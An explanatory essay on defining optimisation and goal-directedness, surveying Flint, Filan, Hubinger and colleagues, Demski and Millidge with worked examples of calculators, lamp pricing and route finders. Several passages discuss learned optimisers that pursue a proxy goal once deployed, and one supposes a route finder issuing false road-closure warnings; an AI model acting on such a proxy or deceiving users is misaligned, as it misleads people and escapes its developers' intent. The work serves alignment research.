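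The same writer thought it was a bigger problem that Filan doesn't know Shin is there. Suppose Alice has spent her life in a room with a button. The people outside have given her overwhelming evidence that pressing it creates nice paintings, though it actually destroys them. She likes paintings, so she presses it regularly. If we looked only at the effects, we would conclude that her goal is to destroy paintings. To get the right answer, we have to ask what pressing the button would achieve on average across the worlds that her evidence leaves open, and that means finding out what she believes. The writer thought that extracting an agent's beliefs was an unsolved problem. If so, a definition meant to judge systems by their effects would still depend on something inside them.

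### Flint's optimising systems

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint treats everything involved as a single physical system rather than asking which object is the optimiser. The system's configuration space is the set of all possible arrangements of its parts. The system is an optimising system if it tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way.

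Like the marble in the bowl, a ball in a valley satisfies the definition. The basin is every place in the valley where one could put the ball, and the target is the bottom, which the ball reaches even if someone nudges it on the way. Flint accepts this result, arguing that optimisation comes in degrees and the ball shows only a weak form of it.

He contrasts this with billiard balls bouncing around a table. They also come to rest, but if someone moves one a few inches while they are in motion, they end up in a different arrangement. A satellite doesn't qualify either, because a push sends it into a new orbit and it has no tendency to return to the old one.

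Flint imagines a house being built inside a sealed chamber that contains the builders, their food and beds, a power source, materials and a blueprint. The builders have suitable incentives to do the work. The target set consists of the arrangements in which a house matches the blueprint. If an intruder knocks down some walls at night, the builders replace them the next day. But a disturbance that kills the builders or destroys the bricks takes the system out of its basin of attraction.

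The bottle cap does not qualify as an optimiser for two related reasons. The water begins inside the bottle and remains there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin of attraction. Also, if someone moves a water molecule outside, it does not tend to go back in.

Flint measures robustness by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand, and how large they can be. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a barrier that would have stopped it rolling. Adding the robot therefore makes the system more robust to barriers, but it also makes the system more fragile in another respect, because changing a single bit in the robot's memory may disable the robot.

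The robot also illustrates what Flint calls duality, the extent to which we can divide a system into an engine that optimises and an object that is optimised. A robot that moves a vase is highly dualistic. A tree is not, although it grows towards full size and can sprout a new trunk after someone fells it. Natural selection explains how trees came to exist, but it isn't a part of the tree that drives its growth. Flint argues that the DNA isn't a separate engine either, since it does nothing without the cells around it.

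A system is retargetable if a tiny change can give it a different target while leaving it equally robust. Changing a few memory registers can make the robot take the vase to another spot, but no comparably small change will make the ball roll somewhere else. The tree falls in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the DNA in all its cells. A thermostat is easy to retarget by turning its dial.

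This approach changes Filan's question about the liver. A person earning money and the economy around her form an optimising system, because she can overcome many obstacles to getting richer. Flint says that asking whether her liver does the optimising makes no more sense than asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. That comparison seems too strong for some of his own cases, such as the robot and the vase, a dualistic system in which we can say which part does the optimising.

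One commenter considered identifying the engine as the part where small changes spoil the result, and the object as the part where they don't, but then noted that a well-built AI should keep working when one of its servers fails. The liver is also a problem for this test. Damage to it can end someone's career, but being necessary to a process isn't enough to make a part its engine. Retargetability may be a better guide. A small change in a person's plans can lead her to pursue something other than money, but it is hard to think of a small change in her liver that would.

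The definition also works for the Go example. Filan thought it would classify him as optimising to win, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent, because it depends on whether the game tends towards a win from many positions, not on what would happen without him.

### Solvers that go straight to the answer

One commenter's biggest objection was that the definition requires time. A system must move from outside a target set to inside it, but some methods of optimisation don't have a series of intermediate states that get closer to the answer.

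Suppose the shopkeeper, who sells 12 lamps a week at £15 and 9 at £18, loses one sale for every pound she adds to the price. At a price of *p* pounds she sells 27 − *p* lamps, and as each costs her £8, her weekly profit is (*p* − 8)(27 − *p*). One program could start from any price and keep moving it in whichever direction raises profit, until it settles at £17.50. If somebody overwrites the current price halfway through, the program continues from the new figure and still settles at £17.50. Another program could use algebra to find where the slope of the profit curve, 35 − 2*p*, is zero, which gives *p* = 17.50. If somebody changes the stored 35 to 25 partway through, this program prints £12.50 and nothing corrects it.

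Both programs find the most profitable price, and in ordinary usage both of them optimise. By Flint's definition, it seems that only the first does. (Even the first is robust only to changes in the current price. If somebody alters the profit formula, it will settle on the wrong answer too.)

Flint replied that methods without repeated improvement are rarer than they look. For instance, solving a quadratic equation usually involves finding a square root, which computers typically do by repeatedly improving an estimate. But he granted that purely direct methods exist, that people call them optimisation, and that his definition leaves them out. He wrote that he was interested in processes that drive the world towards a target and keep doing so despite disturbances, and that "optimizing system" might not be quite the right name for them. The commenter objected that in cases like the square root,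 the repeated improvement solves a sub-problem, not the problem the whole program is meant to solve. An AI could likewise use optimisers on sub-problems and combine their results in some other way, in which case ensuring that each part had the right target would not ensure that the whole did.

Someone else tried to fit the direct method into the definition. The program's output register, the piece of memory that will hold the answer, may contain anything before the program runs and contains the solution afterwards. So the basin is every possible content of the register, and the target is one of them. The original objector replied that this would be true of any deterministic program that outputs something. The calculator's display, for example, goes from whatever it last showed to 180 once the shopkeeper has entered 12 × 15. If this argument makes the algebra program an optimising system,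 then the calculator is one too, and so is nearly every other device with a display.

### Small compared with what?

The choice of configuration space creates a similar difficulty. One can add any number of dummy variables that always return to zero to the description of a system. This makes the basin as large as one likes while the target stays the same size, so any system can appear to optimise powerfully. Flint's essay partly answers this by requiring the configurations to be those of a physical system, not an abstract calculation. But a real computer that keeps setting a real register to zero still seems to qualify. The commenter who raised this problem suggested choosing the simplest configuration space, but doubted that observers with different ideas of simplicity would agree.

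If one end of a metal bar is hot, heat flows until the temperature is even, and this happens from almost any starting distribution. Flint's answer to such examples is that the even states are not a small target set. In a toy bar where each of ten packets of heat can be in the left or right half, there are 1,024 arrangements. Only one has every packet on the left, while 672 have a split no more uneven than six to four. In a real bar, which has vastly more ways to distribute the heat, the arrangements that are close to even make up almost the whole space.

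The answer depends on counting microscopic arrangements. If we count only how many packets are on the left, there are 11 possibilities, from none to ten, and only 3 of them are roughly even. A commenter argued that we normally describe the world in this coarser way, which makes evenness a small target. Another objected that the microscopic count excludes too much. A mushroom growing in a sealed chamber gives off heat, and the total number of arrangements open to the atoms in the chamber goes up, as it must for any closed system. If that increase disqualifies the metal bar, it seems to also disqualify the mushroom, Flint's tree and probably his builders.

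Yudkowsky answered this for his own measure. Setting a switch to the position that saves the world releases a little waste heat, but we care about the switch, not the heat. So relative to a set of preferences, things can become more ordered even as physical disorder grows. Flint could similarly count the positions of the bricks and ignore the warmth the builders give off. But that requires someone to decide which features of the system matter, and someone else could decide that the difference in temperature between the ends of the bar matters.

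Whether the billiard table meets the definition can depend on the choice of target. A commenter asked why the target should not be every arrangement in which all the balls are stationary. The table reaches such an arrangement from almost any start and after almost any disturbance. Flint agreed that the table qualifies in this sense, as does a ball rolling down a hill. He added that his main purpose had been to stop people assuming that all optimisation is performed by an agent. The same commenter worried that the definition would cover anything that changes predictably with age, such as knives that grow blunt with use and leaves that turn yellow in the sun.

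The definition can also be too strict. An AI's sole goal might be to keep a chess set in a particular position for as long as possible, with no interest in restoring it after someone disturbs it. The AI might work very hard to protect the board, but its target set would be the same as its basin, which is one of Flint's reasons for excluding the bottle cap. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible has no target set, since at any speed she would like to go faster. Critics suggested replacing the target set with a utility function, which can rank configurations without dividing them into targets and non-targets.

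That would still leave the question of whose utility function it should be. Abel and colleagues extend their claim about reference frames to adaptivity, which is how much a system's inputs influence its outputs. They quote a 1963 remark by Lotfi Zadeh that every system is adaptive with respect to something. Every system that settles could likewise be said to optimise for the state it settles in. But some choices of utility function, like some choices of frame, are better than others. "House that matches the blueprint" lets us predict what the builders will do if the wall falls, the delivery is late or the mixer breaks, while "all balls stationary" adds little to what we already knew about friction.

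A long review posted under *The ground of optimization* argued that the paper's definition amounts to an attractor in the mathematical sense, and that the clause about disturbances adds nothing, since any system still in its basin will by definition reach the target. The reviewer thought that agency needs learning as well as optimisation. An agent can steer a whole class of worlds towards some outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in, whereas a ball can only roll down the valley it is in. Without this addition, the reviewer warned, a theory of the risks from optimisation would have to treat pandemics and runaway global warming as the same kind of danger as AI. Flint does separate optimising systems from agents, classifying a tree as an optimising system but not a goal-directed agent, and a network that recognises faces as an AI system but not an optimising one. The reviewer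 complained that he does not explain how an optimising system differs from an agent.

### Behaviour or mechanism

Flint's definition, like the test of removal, concerns what a system does, whereas Filan wanted one based on how it works. He was worried about training, in which a developer may use optimisation to select a controller, a neural network that turns observations into actions, because it earns a high score. Without the developer's knowledge, the controller may itself optimise for something that has so far correlated with the score, and may steer towards that instead once in use. The developer would like to discover this by examining the controller before running it. A test of behaviour requires running the system, or at least knowing how it would behave, and Filan thought that one of the main uses of a definition was to help people avoid running such systems.

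Filan gave gradient ascent as an example. This procedure repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases some quantity, and one can see from its instructions that each step tends to improve the result. For the same reason, he rejected definitions that call something an optimiser only if nobody can usefully predict it in mechanical terms, because they fail as soon as someone has the source code. One commenter defended such a view by comparing bacteria to the bubbles in boiling water. Bubbles also grow, travel, divide and vanish, but the commenter argued that nobody credits them with goals because we understand how they work. Filan replied that he fully understood a standard algorithm for choosing among options with unknown payoffs, and could reproduce it at will, but it still seemed to him to be an optimisation algorithm.

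Definitions by mechanism are also difficult, because there is no obvious list of mechanisms that count. A list based on familiar algorithms would leave out the tree, in which Flint could find no separate part that does the optimising. Filan did not offer a definition. When he later reviewed his original argument, he still held that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works, but wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had developed the sort of definition he wanted.

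*Defining optimization*, a more recent page on the wiki of the agent-foundations group Dovetail, says that there is currently no accepted formal definition of an optimising system and that people tend to feel they "know it when they see it". It counts systems with attractors as optimisers, including very simple ones, and treats agents as a more interesting class within them. It doesn't regard the objection that any outcome could have been the target as a serious threat, though it says that a good definition must resolve it. It still lists the bottle cap as a difficult case, because screwing on a cap greatly reduces the range of places where the water can go, yet neither the cap nor the capped bottle seems to optimise.

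Another page, *Order-theoretic optimization*, keeps Yudkowsky's idea of ranking states from worse to better but warns against assuming that the ranking is the system's own preference. We can therefore score the ball in the valley by how low it gets without assuming that it wants to descend. In *About this wiki*, Altair says that he wrote the wiki himself and that readers should take its statements about agents and optimisation as opinion. On Dovetail's view, we don't need to find a goal behind every case of optimisation, but we still need a further theory to distinguish agents from rolling balls.

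*Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, a 2026 paper, studies Lenia, a simulated world where simple rules produce moving patterns that resemble small creatures. It discusses Francis Heylighen's proposal that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin of attraction. By that definition, a ball in a bowl is goal-directed to some extent, because it rolls back to the bottom after a small push. One way to exclude the ball is to consider only systems that are far from equilibrium. But Lenia has no explicit energy variable, so this restriction would also exclude its creatures, which meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness. The paper suggests instead placing balls and creatures on a single spectrum, according to the complexity of their attractors. Its evidence comes from four creatures and one type of disturbance, and it leaves open whether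 the shape of a basin is enough to measure goal-directedness.

*A Matter of Time* objects to any account that ascribes agency wherever an observer can identify a preferred state, because the concept then no longer distinguishes anything. It draws a stricter criterion from living things, which it models as systems that fabricate and assemble their own parts while responding to their surroundings. The resulting distinction resembles Kant's contrast between the tree and the watch. The criterion would exclude the ball and the bottle cap, but also the thermostat and any chess program that runs on a computer somebody else built, however far ahead the program searches.

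## Does a calculator that searches for its answer have a goal?

When the shopkeeper multiplies 12 by 15, her calculator computes 180 directly, without trying out possible answers. By contrast, Flint's first example of an optimising system is a computer that finds the square root of two by starting from a guess and repeatedly improving it. If a pocket calculator does the same when someone presses its square-root key, it contains an optimiser and is a less clear example of a tool without goals.

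### Searching and looking up

The program looks for the number *x* that makes (*x*² − 2)² as small as possible. This expression can't fall below zero, and it equals zero only when *x*² is 2. The program uses gradient descent, so it works out the slope of the expression at the current guess and moves the guess a little way downhill. The slope is 4*x*(*x*² − 2). With a step size of 0.05, the rule is

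new *x* = *x* − 0.05 × 4*x*(*x*² − 2)

At a guess of 1, the slope is −4, so the program raises the guess by 0.2, to 1.2. The slope there is about −2.7, and the next guess is 1.334. Later guesses depend on where the program starts.

| Starting guess | Next guesses | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2, 1.334, 1.393, 1.410 | 1.414 |
| 0.5 | 0.675, 0.883, 1.099, 1.273 | 1.414 |
| −1 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393, −1.410 | −1.414 |
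| 3 | −1.2, −1.334, −1.393, −1.410 | −1.414 |
| 5 | −18, 1,141, about −297 million | Never settles |

Suppose the program has reached 1.393 and someone overwrites the guess with 0.5. The program continues from 0.5 and reaches 1.414 a few steps late. Flint points out that, given enough time, the final output will match the undisturbed one bit for bit. Most software doesn't recover like this. If someone changes an important variable in a web server while it is handling a request, the server will probably crash or return something wrong.

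The search does not recover the expected answer from every start. A start at −1 leads to the negative root, which also squares to 2 but is not the answer people expect from the key. At 5, the slope is so steep that the next guess is −18, past both roots, and each later step overshoots by more than the last. With this step size, the same thing happens from any start above about 3.46 or below about −3.46.

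A second calculator has no such program, only a table in its memory that pairs 2 with 1.414, 3 with 1.732 and so on. When the user presses the square-root key, the calculator copies the matching entry to the display. If the user then overwrites the copied answer with 0.5, it stays at 0.5 because nothing in the machine changes it back.

If nobody interferes with them, the two calculators give the same answer for every number in the table, though a slight delay might distinguish them. Only the searching calculator optimises, at least if we set aside the argument that any program with an output register does. Answers alone can't show whether a calculator optimises, so one has to read its program or interfere with it partway through a calculation.

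### A very small goal

The searching calculator seems to count as goal-directed, since it tends to make a certain memory cell hold 1.414. It reaches that result from different starting points and corrects for interference on the way, so its behaviour has both of Nagel's marks of a goal, plasticity and persistence. Attributing the goal to it is also useful for prediction. Someone who knows what the program is for can predict where the guess will end up after a change to 0.7 without doing the arithmetic.

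But the goal extends no further than that memory cell. If the battery is failing, the calculator takes the same steps until the chip stops working, without saving power or hurrying. If the user presses 3 when she meant to press 2, the guess settles at 1.732 and returns there if disturbed. The steps respond only to the guess and the number she entered, so it would be wrong to say that the calculator's goal is to give its user the answer she needs, or even to display a correct square root.

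Anyone who denies that a marble in a bowl has a goal may want to deny that this program has one too. On a graph, (*x*² − 2)² has two valleys, at 1.414 and −1.414, and the guess moves down the curve much as a marble would. The program is easier to retarget, because changing one stored 2 to a 3 sends it to a different root, whereas the marble needs a different bowl. The program also calculates the slope instead of being pushed by gravity. If the marble has no goal, neither difference obviously gives the program one.

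Whatever we decide about the marble, the searching calculator is not consequentialist. The expression (*x*² − 2)² measures how close a number's square is to 2 and includes no prediction of what will happen when the number appears on the display. The shopkeeper also compared numbers when she reasoned about lamp prices, but she judged each price by what she expected her customers to do.

### Optimisers by internal search

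In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans, strategies or similar things for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. In their terms, a system's purpose is what it was optimised to do, and its goal is what it optimises for, if anything. A bottle cap has a purpose but no goal, because only its designer did any searching.

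The definition includes the algorithms that train neural networks, because they search through possible settings of the network, and planning algorithms, because they search through possible plans. It also includes any network that runs such an algorithm itself. One of the paper's examples is TreeQN, whose designers built a search through possible future states into its calculations. The definition excludes most networks that classify images, as well as plants, which the paper describes as carrying out rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance.

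People count as optimisers, although they don't search all the time. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, host Daniel Filan told Hubinger that he often acted on something like autopilot, such as when he jumped at a loud noise or did what was already in his calendar. Hubinger replied that searching through every option before each movement would take far too much computation. He thought it was enough that people sometimes compare strategies and choose among them, though he didn't think they were the best example of what the paper was about.

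By this definition the searching calculator is an optimiser and the one with the table isn't. The search space is the numbers, and the objective is to make (*x*² − 2)² small. It is hard to say whether the machine represents that objective explicitly. The program needs only the slope, so it may never calculate the score of any guess. A programmer can simplify the whole rule to 1.4*x* − 0.2*x*³, which produces the same guesses apart from rounding. The machine then contains neither the original expression nor anything that looks like a score.

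Filan raised a related puzzle on the podcast. He imagined a maze program by a bad programmer, with a variable called "my_utility" that measures the length of a path and another called "my_maximizer" that minimises whatever it is applied to. The program finds the shortest path, although its variable names suggest that it looks for the longest. Hubinger said that its objective is the opposite of what the label suggests, and that finding a system's objective requires understanding what its parts do. That seems right. But if labels don't matter, then perhaps the tidied-up square-root rule still has its old objective, and "explicitly represented" is a weaker condition than it first appears.

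A behavioural definition would avoid this problem, but it has the worse problem of applying too widely. Hubinger and colleagues call the objective that a system appears to pursue its behavioural objective, and they grant that arguably even a brick has one, which is to behave like that brick. OpenAI Five, a set of networks that reached a roughly professional level at the video game Dota 2, played as if it were trying to win. Hubinger guessed that the networks mostly ran a collection of rules of thumb that training had selected for winning, without much search or any coherent internal objective.

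He cares about the difference because systems that behave alike in training may behave differently later. He described a network trained on small mazes that all have a green arrow at the exit. The network could learn to reach either the exit or the arrow, and nobody can tell which until somebody puts the arrow in the middle of a larger maze. The two calculators are a harmless version of the same problem, since they give the same answers until someone tampers with them.

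Search may not be the right feature to look for inside a system. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say their ultimate worry is optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they have assumed search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

### Selection and control

The most direct challenge to the definition came the same year from the agent-foundations researcher Abram Demski. In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Demski divides what people call optimisation into two clusters and objects that the definition covers only one of them.

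In selection, a process can try any of the candidates, get a score for each, and output a good one at the end. Trying one candidate doesn't make another better or worse, and only the final output matters. A program that tests thousands of bridge designs in simulation works by selection. In control, the system has to steer a single course of events as it unfolds. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which must use readings from its sensors to move its fins. It flies only one path, so it can't try another to see whether that would have been better.

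This affects how we measure optimisation. Yudkowsky's measure compares the outcome that happened with a list of possible outcomes. A selection process already has that list and a rule for scoring it. For the missile, we have to imagine the other paths it could have taken and decide what an unguided missile would have done. We often have to guess the target too, because the missile need not contain an explicit description of it.

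A thermostat is the simplest kind of controller and uses only feedback. A guided missile may also have a simple model of the world that tracks where its target is. Demski suspects, though he wasn't sure about real missiles, that it calculates its steering from formulae without comparing possible trajectories. If so, a missile that represents its target and calculates how to hit it has no goal in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, while a calculator searching for the square root of two does. Most people would find this odd, and it is probably the best reason not to define having a goal as internal search alone.

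A chess program uses both kinds of optimisation. It is a controller with respect to the game, because it plays each game live and can't take back a bad move. But it chooses each move by examining many possible moves and replies, which is selection. When Demski wrote, putting a search inside a controller was the best known way to build a very powerful one, though networks can now also play strong chess without a programmed search. He thought that things start to resemble agents before they contain a search, somewhere around plants and missiles.

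Such a program can also fail in two ways. Its search may be poor at finding the moves that its evaluation rates highly. Or its search may be excellent but its evaluation wrong, so that it reliably finds the move it rates highest and loses the game. Demski compares this difference to the one between a map and the territory.

Demski looked for a single feature that separates selection from control and did not find one. Selection usually has good feedback about each candidate, but a chess search relies on rough estimates of who is ahead, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. In control, earlier choices often change which options remain. This isn't true of a gambler trying to find out which of several slot machines with fixed odds pays best, yet Demski regards her problem as one of control because she loses money on bad choices while she learns. His best candidate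 was that only the end result counts in selection, whereas every result along the way counts in control. But natural selection, which he considered an obvious case of selection, doesn't fit, because each generation has to survive. Some readers replied that natural selection looked to them like control, because it has noisy feedback, can't go back to earlier options and works directly on the world.

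### Direct solution

Some optimisation seems to be neither selection nor control. The algebra program found the best price for lamps, £17.50, without comparing prices or steering anything. In a follow-up to Demski's essay, David Manheim called this direct solution and made it a third category.

Manheim illustrated all three with a rocket. Engineers first solve simplified equations outright to get the basic design. They then simulate many versions and keep the best, which is selection, and alternate between simulations and physical tests. Once the rocket takes off, its guidance system can only control it, firing the engines to keep it close to the chosen path. The system cannot evaluate whether orbiting twice before landing would be better than orbiting once.

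Quanta Magazine's *Risky Giant Steps Can Solve Optimization Problems Faster* (2023) similarly says that, for simple optimisation problems, finding the best solution is just a matter of arithmetic. A reader asked Manheim whether direct solution is a feature of certain problems or of certain methods, and would have classed it as selection. The lamp example suggests that it is a feature of the method, because one program searched for £17.50 and another calculated it for the same problem. But direct solution is available only for problems that somebody knows how to solve.

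One reader of Demski's essay argued that people resort to search when they don't know enough to do without it. Suppose a hot tub is at 60°F and its owner wants it at 102°F. She could simulate thousands of schedules for switching the heater on and off, but none would get there sooner than leaving it on until the water is warm enough. Someone who understands the problem doesn't need to search. Demski thought this was overstated. Search is most useful in chess, where players know the rules perfectly and nothing is hidden or random, so someone can know how a system works without knowing what to do with it.

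The direct solver supports the modest claim that some useful tools pursue no goals. It gives the shopkeeper the same price that a search would, without comparing candidates or correcting itself. So a machine can deliver the best answer without trying to, at least for problems with a known solution.

### Two kinds of analysis

At the end of his essay, Demski suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. An analyst could then view the same system from inside, as something that compares options, or from outside, as something that has one chance to do well.

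Suppose a carpenter is making a frame one metre square and uses the square-root program to find the length of a diagonal brace, √2 metres. If she waits for the program to finish and then cuts the wood at 1.414 metres, the earlier guesses don't affect the brace, and it makes sense to regard the program as selecting a number. Now suppose she wires the program to a saw that cuts at every guess as it arrives. The first cut, at 1 metre, leaves the brace too short, and no later guess can repair it. The program is now controlling a saw, and doing it badly, although its arithmetic hasn't changed.

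One of Hubinger's co-authors agreed that these are two kinds of analysis and explained why the paper had concentrated on selection. Given a very unusual input, a system that selects will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. He had little confidence in this argument. He also said that a distinction based on behaviour alone would be better, since behaviour causes the damage, but that he and his co-authors hadn't managed to find one.

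However, this reply doesn't remove the difference between the two calculators. We may be free to choose whether to measure how often a calculator gives the right square root or to examine how it works inside, but we don't choose the results. When we look inside, we find guesses and corrections in one calculator and only a list in the other.

### What the search is about

Even if the searching calculator has a goal of some kind, it isn't the kind that made people worry about capable machines. Gradient descent compares guesses at a root or settings of a network, although people sometimes picture every optimiser as picking the possible future of the world it likes best. One way to resolve the dispute is to ask not only whether a system searches, but also what it searches over (numbers, board positions or events in the world) and whether the effects of its outputs on the world count towards the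 score.

What a program searches through is limited evidence of whether it has a goal, because numbers can stand for anything. An engineer who trains a network to control a robot uses a program that searches through numbers, which are the strengths of the network's connections. The program may score each set of numbers by how far a simulated robot walks with it. The square-root program also searches through numbers, but its scores depend only on their squares. These searches are so different because of how they score the numbers.

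Saying that a search is about numbers and not about the world runs into a similar problem, because the guess is a pattern of charge in a memory cell, which is as much a part of the world as a bridge is. Flint insists on treating the whole computer as a physical system. But the program gives a guess of 1.4 the same score in any memory cell, on any computer, whether or not anyone reads the result. So a better test is to hold the problem fixed, change what the output will cause, and see whether anything in the system could take account of the change. The searching calculator would still display 1.414 even if that would set off a fire alarm.

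A chess engine does better on this test, but only for consequences on the board, so Arbital counts it as a consequentialist over a narrow domain. The engine gives a low score to a move that captures a queen but allows checkmate two moves later.

A chess engine given a position from a game that ended a century ago does exactly the same search as it would in the middle of a tournament, even though no move will be played. So its search is about chess positions, and it steers a real game only when somebody connects its output to a board. It seems fair to say that the engine has the goal of winning, if winning means what the rules define as a win and not the events that people call winning a match.

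A route finder seems more connected to the world because it scores routes on real roads. Quanta Magazine gives a phone's search for the shortest route as an everyday example of an optimisation problem. If a bridge closes, the program finds another route only once someone updates the map. Until then, it keeps recommending the bridge, because a search can do no better than its model, as Demski says.

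But an ordinary route finder scores the drive, not the effect of displaying the route, and a route can score well even when displaying it makes traffic worse. Suppose a thousand drivers ask for directions at the same moment. A side street takes 10 minutes when it is empty and one minute longer for every hundred drivers who use it, while the main road always takes 15 minutes. A program that scores routes by the traffic when they ask will send everyone down the side street, and they will all take 20 minutes.

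Another program could predict how its own advice will affect traffic and choose the advice that minimizes total driving time. It would send 250 drivers down the side street, where the trip would take 12.5 minutes, and the other 750 along the main road. The average trip would fall from 20 minutes to just over 14. Both programs search through routes on the same map and do nothing except display directions, but only the second selects its outputs by their predicted effects on the world.

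This second program is a consequentialist only about traffic. Its score doesn't include whether the drivers get lost on another day or whether its owner keeps running it. But a narrow score isn't always reassuring. If the program could choose messages as well as routes, and its score still counted only minutes, a false warning of a road closure would score as well as a true one, as long as it diverted the right number of drivers. This can't happen in the calculator's search, because no number gets a better score by changing what somebody does.

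The resolution therefore seems to classify these programs sensibly, but it has gaps. It concerns systems that search, so it doesn't apply to a thermostat, which steers the temperature of a real room without searching. In one respect, the thermostat's goal is more closely tied to the physical world than a chess engine's, since the engine's score would be the same if there were no board. What a system steers towards is partly separate from how it chooses its outputs, so the sophistication of its mechanism doesn't determine whether its goal concerns the physical world or an abstraction.

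It may also be hard to confine a search to the problem it was given. Demski points out that a clever search has to decide what to try next, and that this is a problem of control because each trial uses processing time that the program can't get back. Some algorithms model which candidates are likely to be good, and a few also plan their trials to learn as much as possible. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's old reply to the oracle proposal, that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. But a plan for running trials would extend to the outside world only if the program's options included things like getting another computer. Demski also thinks that planning trials usually takes more time than it saves.

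A competent reader of a hand-written program can find out what the candidates are and what the score depends on. A trained network doesn't come with labels showing which parts are a model of the world and which are a planning algorithm, as one of Demski's readers observed. When Filan asked on AXRP how often trained networks were optimisers in the paper's sense, Hubinger said he had no idea. He guessed that most networks of the time were not, but nobody could look inside them well enough to check whether they were searching.

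## Can stored rules do the work of search?

A calculator that looks up square roots in a table gives the same answers as one that searches for them. If this kind of replacement were always possible, the strong claim would be true. However capable a machine needed to be, its makers could give it a list of what to do in each situation, and it would never have to predict the effects of its outputs. The obvious objection is that the list would be far too long.

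### The book of regulations

Yudkowsky made this objection in a 2021 online debate with Ngo. Ngo had suggested that "something like deontology" is a fairly natural way for minds to operate. Deontology judges acts by rules and duties, and Ngo had in mind an AI that aims at something like obedience instead of an outcome. Yudkowsky replied that if rules worked as well as goals, bureaucracies and books of regulations would be much more efficient than they are.

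Yudkowsky explained that people write regulations when they don't trust an official to reason honestly about how to achieve a goal. The regulators work out which actions would get the result they want, then order the official to take them. But even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, because the world is complicated. A book of regulations that reliably achieved the goal would need rules of the form "if you observe this, do that" for every detail of the world that affects what works. Yudkowsky thought this would take a physically unmanageable number of rules, even if the reader had a perfect memory. A mind that models the world and searches for actions needs only the goal, and can work out what to do as situations arise.

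Suppose the shopkeeper goes on holiday and leaves her assistant to price the lamps. She could tell him to make as much profit as he can. Or she could write instructions that depend on whether a rival has cut his prices, whether the lamp has a scratch, whether the town has had a power cut, and so on. With 20 such yes-or-no questions there are just over a million (2²⁰) possible situations, and with 30 there are more than a billion.

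However, she needs a separate line for each situation only if the answers interact. If a scratch always means £2 off, one line covers scratches, and 20 lines might cover everything. But if a scratch matters only when the rival is cheaper, and then only if there hasn't been a power cut, the book grows quickly. So the strength of Yudkowsky's argument depends on how a task's circumstances combine, which varies a great deal between tasks.

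Ngo accepted the point about complexity, agreed that it makes consequentialism valuable, and called his own original claim far too general. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, later commented that people also like rule-followers because they are easier to reason about and trust, and that people accept some loss of competence in exchange. This explains why regulations survive, but it also implies that they work less well than search.

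### Long multiplication

A calculator that accepts numbers of up to eight digits must handle 10¹⁶ possible multiplications, because each of the two numbers can take 10⁸ values. At eight bytes per answer, a table of all the products would fill 80 million gigabytes, or roughly half that if it listed pairs such as 12 × 15 and 15 × 12 only once. Storing a separate rule for every multiplication is therefore impractical.

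Yet a child can learn long multiplication from a page of instructions and the times tables up to 9 × 9. To multiply 12 by 15, she multiplies 12 by 5 to get 60, multiplies 12 by 1 and shifts the result one place to get 120, and adds the two. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products and a lot of carrying, but no new rules. Each step tells her what to write when she sees certain digits, which is the form Yudkowsky described. She never proposes an answer and checks how good it is, let alone considers its consequences. One page can replace the enormous table because digits interact in a simple way, through their places and the carrying.

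Stored rules are sometimes enough even for beating an opponent, a task that seems to need a consequentialist more than multiplication does. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player could think ahead through her opponent's possible replies, or she could always leave a multiple of four. To do that, she takes one counter, leaving 20, and then takes three whenever her opponent takes one, two when he takes two, and one when he takes three. A machine that follows these rules will win every game in which it moves first, without containing anything that represents the opponent, the future or winning. The same rules also work for a pile of a million and one.

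Like the table that plays noughts and crosses, the machine succeeds only under the rules it was built for. If the players agree that whoever takes the last counter loses, it will still leave multiples of four, so it will take the last counter and lose.

Similar procedures exist for sorting invoices, calculating compound interest, and pricing lamps when sales fall steadily as the price rises. Other tasks have no known procedure. Nobody has found a short rule that gives the best move in chess. It is easy to multiply two very large prime numbers, but mathematicians know of no quick way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. The lack of a known procedure doesn't prove that none exists. The game with the counters also seems to require foresight until somebody explains the trick.

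Somebody had to find the rule, probably by working backwards from the end of the game. A player who faces four counters loses, because whatever she takes, her opponent can take the rest. A player who faces eight also loses, because her opponent can bring the pile down to four, and the same goes for 12, 16 and 20. This is reasoning about consequences, but one person had to do it only once, and the machine can use the rule without repeating it.

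### Paying for the search in advance

For many tasks nobody can state the rule, but a computer can still learn to imitate the results of search. In Conjecture's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay from an AI safety company, Beren Millidge borrowed a distinction from statistics to describe this. A direct optimiser works out the best response to each new situation when it meets it. If *U*(*s*, *a*) is the score of action *a* in situation *s*, then

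direct: output for *s* = the *a* that makes *U*(*s*, *a*) highest

An amortised optimiser instead learns a function from examples of situations and good responses. If *f* is the function and φ stands for its adjustable settings, then

training: choose φ so that *f*(*s*₁; φ), *f*(*s*₂; φ), … come as close as possible to the known good responses *a*₁, *a*₂, …

use: output for *s* = *f*(*s*; φ)

Both methods involve optimisation, but the amortised method does it during training, when it searches for a good φ rather than a good response to the situation at hand. After training, the machine only evaluates *f*. The method is called amortised because the computation done in training is spread over many uses. If a search takes ten seconds per question, while training takes a million seconds and each answer afterwards takes a hundredth of a second, the amortised method takes less total time after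 about 100,000 questions.

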